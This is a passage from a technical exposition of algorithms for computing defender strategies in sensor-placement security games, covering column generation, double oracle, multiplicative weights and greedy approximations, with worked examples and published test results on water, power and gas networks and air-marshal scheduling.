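The second test used the IEEE 2,383-bus system, a standard model of a power grid in which a bus is a point where lines, generators and consumers connect. The attacker tries to manipulate the electrical loads while the readings from ordinary sensors look normal. The defender has 3,037 possible places to put protected sensors, which the attacker can't tamper with. Milošević and colleagues picked 30% of the loads at random to be open to attack, which gave 1,042 targets.

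Here criticality measures how easy an attack is instead of how much harm it does. A load has a criticality of 0.8 if the attacker needs to compromise at most five devices to hit it unnoticed, and 0.2 if he needs more than 20. Each algorithm had ten minutes. The table gives its distance from the best possible result, its running time and the number of locations it used:

| Sensors | Weighted method | Column generation | Multiplicative weights |
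|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0%, 1.6 s, 223 | 0%, 71 s, 373 | 0.3%, 228 s, 430 |
| 100 | 0%, 1.9 s, 318 | 0.4%, 600 s, 868 | 0.4%, 245 s, 737 |
| 150 | 0%, 13 s, 328 | 1.1%, 600 s, 981 | 0.4%, 303 s, 824 |
| 200 | 0%, 5 s, 328 | 8%, 600 s, 1,009 | 0.3%, 412 s, 827 |
| 250 | 0%, 174 s, 344 | 15%, 600 s, 1,024 | 0.3%, 581 s, 1,115 |
| 300 | 0%, 39 s, 344 | 24%, 600 s, 1,086 | 0.3%, 591 s, 612 |

The weighted method's two bounds were equal in all six cases, which proves that its defences were optimal. Column generation ran out of time in every case except the first. Multiplicative weights came within 0.4% of the best result, much closer than its theoretical guarantee, but took 393 seconds on average. The weighted method's six times in the table average 39 seconds, about a tenth as long, though Milošević and colleagues give the average as 29 seconds.

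Column generation did better than multiplicative weights on the water network, so multiplicative weights is not always the better algorithm. The two solve nearly the same integer program at every step, so the difference must come from how many steps they need or how hard each step is.

The weighted method can also slow down, as it does in the case with 250 sensors. In a preprint of the same study, Milošević and colleagues observe that the hardest cases have many sensors, but far fewer than a full cover needs.

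The number of locations in the weighted method's defences rises in steps, with no change between 150 and 200 sensors or between 250 and 300. Milošević and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of security levels. With few sensors, the defender protects only the loads that are easiest to attack, and she starts protecting the next level when she has enough sensors to make it worthwhile. The small network with one minor component showed the same pattern, as that component became worth watching only with the third sensor.

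A utility that wants a simpler schedule can add a limit on the number of locations to the first program and see how much protection it would lose. If the bounds do not meet, as happened on the water network, the analyst can try to improve the weighted defence by using it as the starting point for column generation or multiplicative weights.

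## How can the error guide improvements when the exact equilibrium is unknown?

The 3.6% error of the weighted defence on the Kentucky water network was measured against the exact solution. For a larger network, an analyst may not have an exact solution. Column generation is still useful then, because each round produces a defence at least as good as the last, and the same calculations give an upper bound on how much better any other defence could be.

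### One round of column generation

The analyst keeps a list of placements, which at first might contain only those that the cover strategy uses. Milošević and colleagues then repeat four steps:

1. Solve the defender's linear program with only the placements on the list. The solution is a mixed strategy p and its worst-case loss.
2. Read off attack probabilities q from the dual solution of the same program.
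3. Search all possible placements, including those not on the list, for the one with the smallest expected loss against q.
4. If this placement loses less against q than p does, add it to the list and return to the first step. Otherwise stop, because p is an equilibrium defence.

The program in the first step has one probability for each placement on the list and one constraint for each component, so it stays small for many rounds. The solver also computes a dual value for each component, which is the rate at which the defender's worst-case loss would rise if we added a small amount to her expected loss from attacks on that component. The dual values are never negative, and they sum to 1 because adding the same amount to the loss from every attack raises the worst case by that amount. They can therefore serve as attack probabilities. By the duality theorem, they describe the best attack on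 a defender who can use only the placements on the list.

The third step is the hard one. Milošević and colleagues write it as an integer program in which x_v is 1 if location v gets a sensor, and y_e is 1 if component e goes unwatched:

- choose the x_v and y_e so as to minimise the total of q_e w_e y_e, subject to y_e being 1 for every component that no chosen location watches, and at most b1 of the x_v being 1.

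For a network with 1,332 locations and as many components, this program has 2,664 yes-or-no variables and 1,333 constraints, whether the defender has five sensors or 150. It is still NP-hard, but modern software can often solve programs of this size.

Sometimes the first step, reweighting the existing placements, is enough. In the earlier network with criticalities of 1 and 0.2, cycling one sensor already uses both placements, so the linear program only needs to change their probabilities from one half each to 5/6 and 1/6. The search then finds no placements to add. If the defender's loss falls only after the search adds new placements, reweighting the old ones was not enough.

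### Two bounds from every round

The linear program has a constraint for every component, so its optimal value is the defender's true worst-case loss under p, which is the upper bound U. The search in the third step finds the smallest loss any placement can achieve against q, which is the lower bound G. The analyst therefore has a certified gap, U − G, after every round without knowing the equilibrium.

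The attack q is a best response to p because it uses only components where the loss reaches the worst case. The attacker's regret is therefore zero, and the whole gap is the defender's regret. Milošević and colleagues decide whether to stop by calculating the reduced cost, which equals G − U. They use only its sign, but its absolute value is also useful because it equals the certified gap.

On the three-component network, the procedure starts with v1 and v2. In the first round, the linear program gives each a probability of 1/2, and the worst-case loss is 1/2. The dual solution splits the attacks equally between e1 and e3, because the defender always watches e2. A sensor at v3 watches both e1 and e3, so the loss against this attack is 0. The upper bound is therefore 1/2 and the lower bound is 0.

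The analyst adds v3. In the second round, the program gives each of the three locations a probability of 1/3, and the dual solution gives each of the three components a probability of 1/3. Every placement now loses 1/3 against the attack, so both bounds are 1/3 and the run ends.

Dahan and colleagues also use column generation, but they take the lower bound from the set packing when they measure the error during a run. If r is the detection rate that the current defence guarantees, their certified gap is

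b1b2(1/max{b1, m\*} − r/b1).

At the end of the run above, r is 2/3 and m\* is 1, so this formula gives a gap of 1/3 even though the defence is optimal. More rounds would not reduce it. Dahan and colleagues would still stop at the right moment, because they use the best response to test for an exact equilibrium. But an analyst who had to stop early and relied on the packing could badly underrate her defence.

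### A poor strategy or a poor bound?

The certified gap has two parts:

U − G = (U − V) + (V − G).

The first part of the error is the defender's shortfall, which can lower her payoff if an attack comes. The second part is the weakness of the attack that supplies the lower bound. It doesn't affect her payoff, but it can make a good defence look bad.

This happens with the two copies of the three-component network and three sensors, where the value of the game is 1/6. Suppose the analyst starts with the four placements of the cover strategy:

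| Round | Placements on the list | Upper bound | Lower bound | Certified gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rounds, some components are so well watched that the attack doesn't target them. The defender can then find a placement that catches every attack, so the lower bound is 0. After the second round, the certified gap is six times the shortfall.

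The analyst could have found this out earlier by trying the uniform attack, which guarantees a gain of 1/6. With this lower bound, the gap would have equalled the shortfall from the first round. The set packing would not have helped, because it contains only two components and the defender has three sensors.

When a gap is large, it makes sense to try a few other attacks first, such as a uniform one or the weighted packing from the previous section. Each requires only one search for a best placement, and the utility doesn't have to change anything. If the lower bound rises a lot, the defence was better than it looked. If it hardly rises, the defence is a more likely cause of the gap, though the analyst can't be sure until one of the bounds improves. She can then run more rounds to find better placements.

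If the two bounds meet at a loss that is still unacceptable, neither remedy will help. In the three-component network, for example, the defender needs a second sensor to reduce the loss below 1/3.

### When the attacker also has too many options

Column generation needs a constraint for every attack. This is easy when the attacker picks one component, but not when he picks a route through a city or a large group of targets. The double oracle method avoids the problem by growing a list of strategies for each player. An oracle here is a subroutine that returns a best response.

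*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) developed the double oracle method for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. The paper first describes a single oracle method, essentially column generation from the robot's side, which adds paths for the robot but needs a complete list of the opponent's sensor placements. The double oracle method adds strategies for both players, so it never needs a complete list for either.

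In each round, the method solves the game restricted to the two lists, which gives a strategy for each player. It then finds each player's best response among all possible strategies and adds both responses to the lists. The attacker's best response to the defender's strategy gives the upper bound, and the defender's best response to the attacker's strategy gives the lower bound. The value of the restricted game is not itself a bound, because either player's list might be missing a good strategy.

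On the three-component network, a run that starts with v1 and e3 might go like this:

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Value of restricted game | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v1 | e3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | v1, v2 | e3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | v1, v2 | e1, e3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | v1, v2, v3 | e1, e3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | v1, v2, v3 | e1, e2, e3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

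The fourth round makes the defence worse. Only e1 and e3 are on the attacker's list, so the restricted solution keeps the sensor at v3, which monitors both of them and leaves e2 exposed. An analyst who had to stop there would do better to use the defence from the third round. With column generation, the defence can't get worse from one round to the next, because every component is in the program from the start and the old strategy remains available.

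Double oracle can still be very fast. In McMahan and colleagues' smallest test, an ordinary linear program took 57 seconds and double oracle took 1.9. In a larger test, the linear program took 8,713 seconds and double oracle took 18, although the linear program was also running short of memory. Double oracle needed between 14 and 47 rounds on the seven problems. They warn that the method is slower than solving the game directly if every strategy ends up on the lists, but many strategies never will. Their robot, for instance, has no reason to consider a path that contains a loop.

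Column generation is usually the more natural choice for the monitoring game, because the defender can often plan as if there were a single attack.

### When to stop

McMahan and colleagues stop when the difference between the upper and lower bounds falls below a chosen ε. An analyst can tighten this rule by comparing the lowest upper bound with the highest lower bound from any round so far. These can come from different rounds because the limit one defence places on losses and the gain one attack guarantees still hold in later rounds.

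The choice of ε depends on the application. *Layered Graph Security Games* (2024), which applies double oracle to problems such as pursuit and counter-terrorism, sets the tolerance at 0.001. A utility company with only rough estimates of how critical its assets are would gain little from such a precise solution.

According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), researchers usually follow a simpler rule and stop double oracle when the value of the restricted game changes by less than some threshold between rounds. This is less safe because a small change shows only that the last addition made little difference.

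Suppose a defender has one sensor to protect three components of criticality 1, each watched from its own location. If column generation starts with only v1, the other two components are unwatched and the worst-case loss is 1. The program may split the attacks equally between those two, which gives a lower bound of 1/2. Adding v2 leaves the third component unwatched, so the loss is still 1, and the lower bound falls to 0 because every attack now goes to that component. An analyst who stopped here because the loss had not changed would have a defence that fails completely against an attack on the third component, although one more round would bring both bounds to 2/3. She could have seen from the certified gap that the defence might be far from optimal, since the gap was still 1/2 even with the best bounds from both rounds.

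A decision can be clear long before the gap closes. Dahan and colleagues use column generation to find the smallest number of detectors that meets a target detection rate. They start with the number that the set cover shows is enough and compute the equilibrium, then remove one detector at a time and recompute until the rate falls below the target.

The analyst doesn't need the exact equilibrium for each number of detectors. With equal criticalities of 1 and one attack, a given number is enough once 1 − U reaches the target, and too small once 1 − G falls below it. In the three-component network with a target of 2/3, the set cover and set packing could not show whether the utility needed one detector or two, but two rounds of column generation show that one is enough.

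### Tests on two water networks

Milošević and colleagues tested column generation on ky4 and ky8, two water networks from the same collection as ky5. Every pump, junction and tank was both a possible sensor location and a possible target. This gave 964 locations in ky4 and 1,332 in ky8.

Column generation, starting from the cover strategy, found an exact equilibrium in every case. The longest run took 1,180 seconds. Running time grew rapidly with network size and the number of sensors, and Milošević and colleagues suggest that exact solutions may become impractical beyond several thousand nodes.

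Another test, on ky8 with 150 sensors, measured what an analyst would gain by stopping early. There are about 10²⁰² ways to place the sensors at 1,332 locations. At the start, the defender's worst-case loss was about twice the value of the game. After 700 rounds and 391 seconds, it was 1.11 times the value.

Reaching the exact equilibrium took about three times as long, so the first third of the running time removed almost nine-tenths of the avoidable loss and the other two-thirds removed the rest. This slow progress near the end is a good reason to stop early.

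An analyst would not know the ratio of 1.11 during the run, because calculating it requires the value of the game. She would see only the bounds. Milošević and colleagues do not report the lower bound at each round, so it is unclear how soon she could have proved that her defence was within 11% of the best.

The starting point was much worse than in Dahan and colleagues' test of ky8, where the cover strategy was already optimal. They were looking for pipe leaks, all equally serious, and 45 detectors could monitor every pipe. In the contamination version, even 150 sensors can't monitor every component, and some components are more critical than others. The cover strategy ignores these differences, which probably explains much of the initial loss.

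Milošević and colleagues generated the criticalities at random, so a real town might give different results. In *GUARD*, Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) built more realistic security games from public data. One is about protecting elephants in a national park in Cameroon and uses the movements of GPS-collared animals. Another is about protecting power, medical and other sites in Manhattan's Chinatown, with values based partly on how many people live nearby.

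Double oracle generally converged faster and more smoothly in these realistic games than in randomised versions. The bounds in some randomised Chinatown games swung widely. Solutions to the realistic elephant games also mixed fewer strategies, about 40% to 70% as many as solutions to the randomised ones.

This may not mean that column generation would do better on a real water network than on ky8 with random criticalities, because random criticalities could make a test either harder or easier. For the comparison of solution sizes, Krever and colleagues replaced every payoff with a random number, while Milošević and colleagues kept the network's structure. When Krever and colleagues randomised only the value of each target, in games that were not zero-sum, the solutions became simpler. One Chinatown defence used 14 plans with realistic values but only one with random values.

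### How many rounds can a run need?

Every round of double oracle before the last adds a new strategy for at least one player, so a run must eventually end, but with 10²⁰² placements that could take far too long. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that in practice the algorithm often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to list. They also prove that it can be extremely slow.

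In one example, two players each name a number. The player with the larger number wins 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one, and equal numbers are a draw. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the largest number allowed. But the best response to any smaller number is the next one up, so double oracle moves up by only one number per iteration.

With 20 binary digits there are 1,048,576 numbers, so if both players start below 500,000, the run takes more than 500,000 rounds. The error stays at 1 or more until the largest number joins one of the lists. Before then, each player can win at least 1 by naming a number above everything on the opponent's list, although the value of the game is 0. An analyst who stopped after 100,000 rounds would have gained almost nothing, even though the equilibrium uses just one strategy for each player.

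Approximation helps much more in another of their games, where one player picks a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium has to include every string, so with 20 digits the run again takes a huge number of rounds to reach one. But after 2t rounds the error is only 1/t, so 200 rounds are enough for an error of 0.01.

Zhang and Sandholm's examples show that neither a finite list of strategies nor even a very simple equilibrium guarantees that column generation will finish quickly. The examples are not monitoring games, however, and they do not prove that column generation can be this slow on a sensor network.

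*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) adds an exploration and selection step to a generalisation of double oracle that can use learned best responses. With exact best responses, the new method still reaches an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Its expected number of rounds is also bounded on a constructed game where the standard method shows its worst-case behaviour. A useful bound on the number of rounds for games in general remains difficult to obtain.

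Another approach saves time within each round. Online Double Oracle adjusts the probabilities a little at a time with multiplicative weights instead of solving the restricted game exactly. When it finds a new strategy, it resets all the weights to be equal, which discards the progress from earlier steps. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the restricted game from the start.

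The total loss of a placement S against t past attacks is t times its loss against their average, so we can calculate it without replaying each attack. If two strategies have weights of 2 and 1, and a new one gets a weight of 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would instead give each strategy a probability of 1/3.

Let k be the length of the longer list at the end and T the number of learning steps. Wang and colleagues prove that their method's error, measured as the sum of the two regrets, is at most proportional to √(k/T), compared with √(k ln k/T) for Online Double Oracle. If k is 100, the new bound is about half as large, ignoring constants. Halving either bound still takes four times as many steps.

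The proof also assumes that the total weight new strategies take from old ones grows no faster than k. Wang and colleagues support this assumption with experiments. More importantly for a defender, the guarantee covers only the strategies on the final lists. She still needs a best response from the full game to rule out a damaging attack that the run never found.

### Keeping the schedule manageable

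Column generation can also make a defence harder to carry out. Each round can add another placement to the n\* in the cover strategy, and crews may have to rehearse every placement that the final strategy uses. Xu's bound for ky8 is that an optimal strategy needs at most 1,333 placements. Dahan and colleagues suggest running only a few rounds and stopping when the extra protection doesn't justify a longer schedule.

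The defender can also shorten the schedule afterwards. Suppose she drops the rarest placements, which together are used on a share δ of days, and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each component then goes unwatched at most 1/(1 − δ) times as often as before, so her worst-case loss rises from U to at most U/(1 − δ). For example, dropping placements used on 5% of days raises the loss by at most 5.3%. She may recover part of this increase by solving the linear program again with only the remaining placements.

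## What can be guaranteed when even the best response must be approximated?

Column generation relies on an exact search for the defender's best response in every round. On a large network this search can be too slow, and imperfect sensors make it harder. The analyst can replace it with a faster method that finds a good placement rather than the best one. She then needs to know how much the errors in individual rounds can harm the final defence.

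### Sensors that miss attacks

Bahamondes and Dahan (2024), in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, give each location v a detection probability a_v. An infrared camera, for example, works less well over a buried pipe. A sensor at v detects an attack on any component in its monitoring set with probability a_v, independently of the other sensors. If the defender uses placement S and the attacker hits the set of components A, the expected number of undetected attacks is

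L(S, A) = Σ ∏ (1 − a_v),

where the sum runs over the components e in A and the product runs over the locations in S that watch e. If two sensors with detection probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 watch the same component, an attack on it gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If no sensor watches it, the product is empty and equals 1.

Finding the placement that minimises this loss is NP-hard, even when there is only one attack, all detection probabilities are equal and each component can be watched from at most two locations. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether k nodes can touch every link of a network. In the simplest case, the sensors are perfect, the nodes are sensor locations, the links are components, and the attacker picks a link uniformly at random. The defender then loses nothing exactly when the k sensors touch every link, so a fast algorithm for finding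 best responses would also solve vertex cover.

An integer program can still find the best response, but it is much larger than the one for perfect sensors because it must track, location by location, the probability that each attack is still undetected. For France's gas network, with 828 locations and 964 pipelines, the program has about 800,000 variables instead of about 1,800.

### Diminishing returns

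Each extra sensor on a component helps less than the one before. If an attack is certain and each sensor detects it with probability 0.8, the first sensor cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.2, and the second cuts it from 0.2 to 0.04. Because of these diminishing returns, the loss is supermodular and the number of detected attacks is submodular.

Curvature, written c, measures how strong the effect is. Each location has a ratio, which is the benefit of a sensor there when every other location has one, divided by its benefit when no other location does. The curvature is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. It is 0 if monitoring sets do not overlap, and 1 if some useful location becomes worthless once all the others have sensors.

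In the three-component network with detection probabilities of 0.8 and a uniform attack, a sensor at v1 reduces the loss by 0.533 if it is placed first and by 0.107 if it is placed last. The ratio of the second reduction to the first is 0.2, so c = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

### Two greedy methods

Forward greedy starts with no sensors and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the loss most, until it has placed all b1. Reverse greedy starts with a sensor at every location and repeatedly removes the one whose removal increases the loss least, until b1 are left.

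Forward and reverse greedy can give different results in the earlier greedy set cover example, where v1 and v2 together watch all six components and v3 watches all but e1 and e6. Suppose the defender has two perfect sensors and the attack is uniform. Forward greedy picks v3 first and can then add only one of the others, so it misses one attack in six. Reverse greedy removes v3 and keeps v1 and v2, which detect every attack.

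Reverse greedy also has the stronger guarantee. Its loss is at most 1/(1 − c) times the smallest possible loss. Bahamondes and Dahan show that this factor is at most 1/(1 − a)^k, where a is the highest detection probability and at most k locations can watch any one component. The exponent can be lowered to k − 1, because a sensor overlaps with at most k − 1 others on any component.

Even the tighter version is often too weak to help. In the three-component network, it gives a factor of 5. The value of the game with one such sensor is 0.467, and five times that is more than the defender could lose by doing nothing. Better sensors make the guarantee weaker because they leave less for a second sensor to catch. If the detection probabilities were 0.5, the factor would be 2.

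### Multiplicative weights

A method for best responses, exact or approximate, can be used inside the multiplicative weights algorithm. With one attack, the algorithm gives every component a weight of 1 and then repeats three steps:

1. Set the attack probabilities in proportion to the weights.
2. Find the defender's best response to this attack.
3. Multiply each component's weight by e^(ηu), where u is the probability that an attack there would go undetected under this placement, and η is a fixed step size.

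Poorly watched components gain weight, so they count for more when the defender chooses later placements. Her final strategy is the average of her responses, meaning that she picks a round at random and uses its placement.

On the three-component network with one perfect sensor, let η be ln 2, so that a missed component's weight doubles:

| Round | Weights of e1, e2, e3 | Defender's response | Component missed |
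|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | v1 | e3 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | v2 | e1 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 2 | v3 | e2 |

The weights are then equal again. The average of the three responses puts the sensor at each location a third of the time, which is the exact equilibrium. An analyst who stopped after a fourth round would have used v1 twice, and her worst-case loss would be 1/2.

To bound the error in general, follow the total weight. Let m be the number of components and ℓ_t the defender's expected loss in round t. The total starts at m, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that it grows in round t by a factor of at most e^(ηℓ_t + η²/8). But the total can never be smaller than the weight of any one component, which after T rounds is e raised to η times the sum of its u values. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives, for every component,

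average u ≤ average ℓ_t + ln m/(ηT) + η/8.

The left-hand side is the loss from attacking that component when the defender uses her averaged strategy. On the right, ℓ_t is never more than the value of the game, V, because a best response to any attack loses at most V. The last two terms are smallest when η = √(8 ln m/T), which gives

U ≤ V + √(ln m/(2T)).

For 1,000 components and an error of 0.05, T must be at least 6.91/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,400 rounds. The step size is then 0.2, so a missed component's weight rises by 22% in a round.

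The averaged attack guarantees a gain of at least the average ℓ_t, so the certified gap is also at most 0.05. Bahamondes and Dahan prove a looser bound, which would require about 11,000 rounds here. The 2,480 rounds in Milošević and colleagues' test on the Kentucky water network are consistent with that looser bound, whereas the tighter one would have required only about 310.

The number of placements doesn't appear in the formula. Gupta, Goemans and Jaillet (2016) state in *Solving Combinatorial Games using Products, Projections and Lexicographically Optimal Bases* that, in general, the number of rounds grows with ln N/ε², where N is the number of pure strategies of the player whose weights change. Here that player is the attacker, who has one strategy for each component.

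An attacker with several attacks has far too many plans to give each one a weight, so Bahamondes and Dahan update only the marginal probability of an attack on each component. After an update, these probabilities may exceed 1 or add up to more than b2, so the algorithm scales them down by a common factor and caps them at 1. For example, with two attacks, updated values of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 become 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. This correction takes time proportional to the number of components.

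### What an approximate response does to the guarantee

Suppose the defender's method only guarantees a loss of at most ρ times the smallest possible loss in each round. Then ℓ_t can be as large as ρV, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. With ε for the error from stopping after T rounds, the result is

U ≤ ρV + ε.

If ρ = 1.1, V = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the defender's worst-case loss is at most 0.27. More rounds reduce ε but do not change ρ.

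Column generation has the same guarantee. It stops when the best placement it can find loses at least U − ε against the current attack. That placement loses at most ρV, so U is at most ρV + ε. But column generation may need an exponential number of rounds before stopping, while multiplicative weights needs a polynomial number.

In either case, an analyst computing the certified gap can't use the loss of a placement found by approximate search as a lower bound on V, because a better placement may exist. Dividing that loss by ρ gives a valid bound. If she doesn't know ρ, or it is too large to be useful, she can get a bound from a set packing. She can also run the exact integer program on the final attack and stop it early, since the software usually reports a proven lower bound when it stops.

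### Counting detected attacks or missed attacks

A better guarantee is possible if the defender counts the attacks she detects. Forward greedy then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. At every step, some location in the best placement would close at least 1/b1 of the remaining gap to the best result, and greedy's choice closes at least as much. After b1 steps, at most (1 − 1/b1)^b1 of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

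*Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments*, by Krause, Roper and Golovin, uses submodular optimisation in this way in RSense, an algorithm that manages sensor networks or mobile sensors such as drones. According to Bahamondes and Dahan, the paper combines approximate responses with multiplicative weights. With greedy responses, the defender is guaranteed a detection rate of at least 63% of the best possible rate, minus ε.

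When the curvature is 1, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a finite approximation factor for missed attacks unless P = NP. If the best placement misses nothing, any multiple of its loss is still zero, so a method with such a guarantee would have to find a perfect placement. Bahamondes and Dahan show that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Greedy's guarantee for detected attacks can also allow many more misses than necessary. If the best placement detects 99% of attacks, greedy is guaranteed to detect about 63%, so it might miss 37 times as many attacks as the best placement.

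The defender still has the detection guarantee, which she can restate as a limit on her loss. With one attack, greedy responses keep her worst-case loss below 0.632V + 0.368 + ε. This limit is weak: for V = 0.3, it is about 0.56 + ε.

The additive error can also cause problems for detection. If the best detection rate a defender can guarantee is 5%, an ε of 0.05 eliminates the guarantee. To lose only one percentage point of the factor, she would need ε = 0.0005, which takes about 14 million rounds with 1,000 components. The problem is worse when payoffs differ greatly in size, because the additive error is proportional to the largest one. Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, avoid this by capping large payoffs during the updates and leaving small ones unchanged. Their method guarantees a factor of 1 − 1/e − ε in polynomial time, with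 no separate additive error.

These methods need a manageable list of attacks. Wilder (2017), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, considers an attacker who chooses a path through a network, so both sides have exponentially many strategies. Bahamondes and Dahan report that his method guarantees a factor of (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%.

### Tests on gas networks

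Bahamondes and Dahan tested their methods on the gas networks of five European countries and five US states. The detectors are drones with infrared cameras, which patrol all pipelines within 50 km of a compressor station or processing plant. Each location has a random detection probability between 0.5 and 1, and the attacker can hit 2% of the pipelines at once. In most of the networks, the defender has just enough detectors to monitor 80% of the pipelines.

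The table compares exact column generation with four approximate methods on five of the networks. Errors are relative to the value of the game, measured in undetected attacks:

| Network | Exact | Column generation, forward greedy | Column generation, reverse greedy | Multiplicative weights, forward greedy | Multiplicative weights, reverse greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1.6 s | 0%, 0.3 s | 1.1%, 0.2 s | 1.1%, 3 s | 2.2%, 9 s |
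| Texas | 4,826 s | 0.4%, 508 s | 0.4%, 478 s | 0.8%, 148 s | 1.1%, 358 s |
| Italy | 9,601 s | 1.4%, 3 s | 4.9%, 3 s | 1.3%, 19 s | 6.6%, 64 s |
| France | 15,645 s | 1.0%, 40 s | 2.4%, 34 s | 1.1%, 49 s | 3.8%, 341 s |
| Germany | 22,569 s | 0.9%, 24 s | 3.1%, 19 s | 1.2%, 41 s | 4.1%, 265 s |

Across all ten networks, the error was at most 1.5% for forward greedy and 6.6% for reverse greedy. These results are far better than the theoretical guarantees. With 828 random detection probabilities, the highest is likely to be about 0.999, so the general bound for reverse greedy would allow a loss more than a thousand times the optimum.

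Forward greedy also did better than reverse greedy, although its guarantee is weaker. One likely reason is that the defender has few detectors, so forward greedy makes fewer choices that could be wrong. In France, it makes 25 choices, while reverse greedy makes 803.

The percentages are small partly because the defender misses so many attacks anyway. In France, the optimal defence misses 15.2 of 20 attacks, so an error of 1% is about 0.15 attacks, or roughly 3% of the attacks she could have detected.

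With more detectors on the French network, exact solutions became too slow to compute. Column generation with greedy responses also slowed, and multiplicative weights with forward greedy was up to ten times faster than the other methods. Bahamondes and Dahan recommend it for large numbers of detectors, but they could not measure its error in those cases because the value of the game was unknown.

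Multiplicative weights also produces very long schedules. For France it used about 6,000 placements, one for almost every round, while the exact strategies used 91 and the greedy versions of column generation used 123 to 146. Kawase and Sumita point out that a final linear program can shorten such a mixture without weakening it. For France this would leave fewer than 1,000 placements, which is still a lot for a drone crew.

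### Mixing good and bad sensors

In these tests, accuracy depends on the location. It can also depend on the sensor, for example when a utility owns both old and new models. McCann and Dahan handle this case with a smallest set cover. They assign each component to one location in the cover, giving priority to the largest monitoring sets, and then treat the sets as if they did not overlap.

They tested this method on a Kentucky water network with 420 locations and 492 components. The best sensor was perfectly accurate, and each further sensor was five percentage points less accurate. With one to ten sensors and a single attack, the worst-case loss was within 2% of the value of the game, and the calculation took 0.11 seconds. The error grew with the number of sensors, because the method ignores the benefit of coordinating sensors whose ranges overlap.

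McCann and Dahan leave a proven guarantee to future work, but for a single attack, one follows from the earlier argument about covers and packings. Let Λ be the sum of the sensors' accuracies. If each sensor spends equal time at each of the n\* locations in the cover, the defender detects an attack on any component with probability at least Λ/n\*. If the attacker picks his target uniformly at random from a packing of m\* components, and the defender has no more than m\* sensors, she detects the attack with probability at most Λ/m\*. By rotating her sensors through the cover, she therefore loses at most a fraction 1 − m\*/n\* of the best detection rate, the same bound as with perfect sensors.

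### Air marshals and airport screening

Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues avoid best responses altogether in *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2018). They study zero-sum versions of two problems that earlier software could solve only on a small scale. The best exact program for air marshals handled about 200 flights, but about 3,500 international flights leave the United States every day. The limit for passenger screening was 110 flights an hour, half of what Atlanta's airport can handle.

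Their method first solves a linear program for the marginal probabilities, ignoring whether any mixture of real schedules can achieve them. It then uses comb sampling to turn the marginals into a schedule. Suppose three assignments have probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Comb sampling lays segments of these lengths end to end on a line of length 2, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and marks the line at that number and at that number plus 1. A draw of 0.3 marks 0.3 and 1.3, which selects the first and third assignments. Every draw selects exactly two assignments, and each assignment's chance of being selected equals its marginal probability.

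The result may break other rules, such as the one against putting two air marshals on the same flight. The last step repairs these violations while trying to change the defender's payoff as little as possible. Sinha and colleagues generate 1,000 schedules this way and choose among them at random.

In the air marshal tests, column generation reached its one-hour limit at 700 flights, while the new method took a few seconds and was up to 1,000 times faster. It solved problems with 3,500 flights in under five seconds. It lost 19% of solution quality with 300 flights and 5% with 900. For screening, the new method was at least 360 times faster than the best earlier method, with an average loss of at most 1.5%.

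The 5% figure needs some caution. Column generation had already run out of time at 700 flights, so its solution for 900 may not have been optimal. The defender also lost 1 from every attack she stopped, and between 2 and 10 from every attack she did not. This minimum loss makes percentage losses look smaller.

Sinha and colleagues also prove that such results cannot hold for every network. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either problem to within a logarithmic factor. In their more general model, no such algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor, because deciding whether any allocation satisfies all the constraints can be NP-hard.

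Their own guarantee for air marshals is a factor of 2^C × k, where k is the number of marshals and C is the largest number of flights that share a schedule with any one flight. With 900 flights, ten marshals and 1,000 schedules of five flights each, the average flight shares schedules with about 20 others, so the factor is at least 10 million. As with the gas networks, the evidence for the method comes from the tests. A planner with 3,500 flights can do better than rely on those tests, because the marginal program gives a bound on what any schedule could achieve. Comparing her schedule with that bound gives her a certified limit on how far it falls short of the best possible.

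### From approximate equilibria back to best responses

Xu's theorem shows that, for exact solutions, a fast method for finding best responses gives a fast method for finding equilibria, and vice versa. When the solutions are approximate, multiplicative weights still gives a way to get from best responses to equilibria, with a small additive error. Xu listed the converse as an open problem in 2016. It is unclear, for example, whether a fast method for finding defences within 10% of optimal can also be used to find nearly optimal responses to any given attack.

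Sinha and colleagues give a partial answer. They turn a best-response problem into a game with a single target, where each assignment contributes a different amount to the target's protection. An approximate equilibrium of this game is a mixture of placements, and at least one of them must be as good as the average. That placement is an approximate best response with the same factor. (Their theorem states the opposite direction, from best responses to equilibria, but this is what the proof shows.)

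The argument does not answer Xu's question, because in his model a placement covers a target either fully or not at all. A game with one such target is trivial, and the construction is no longer possible.

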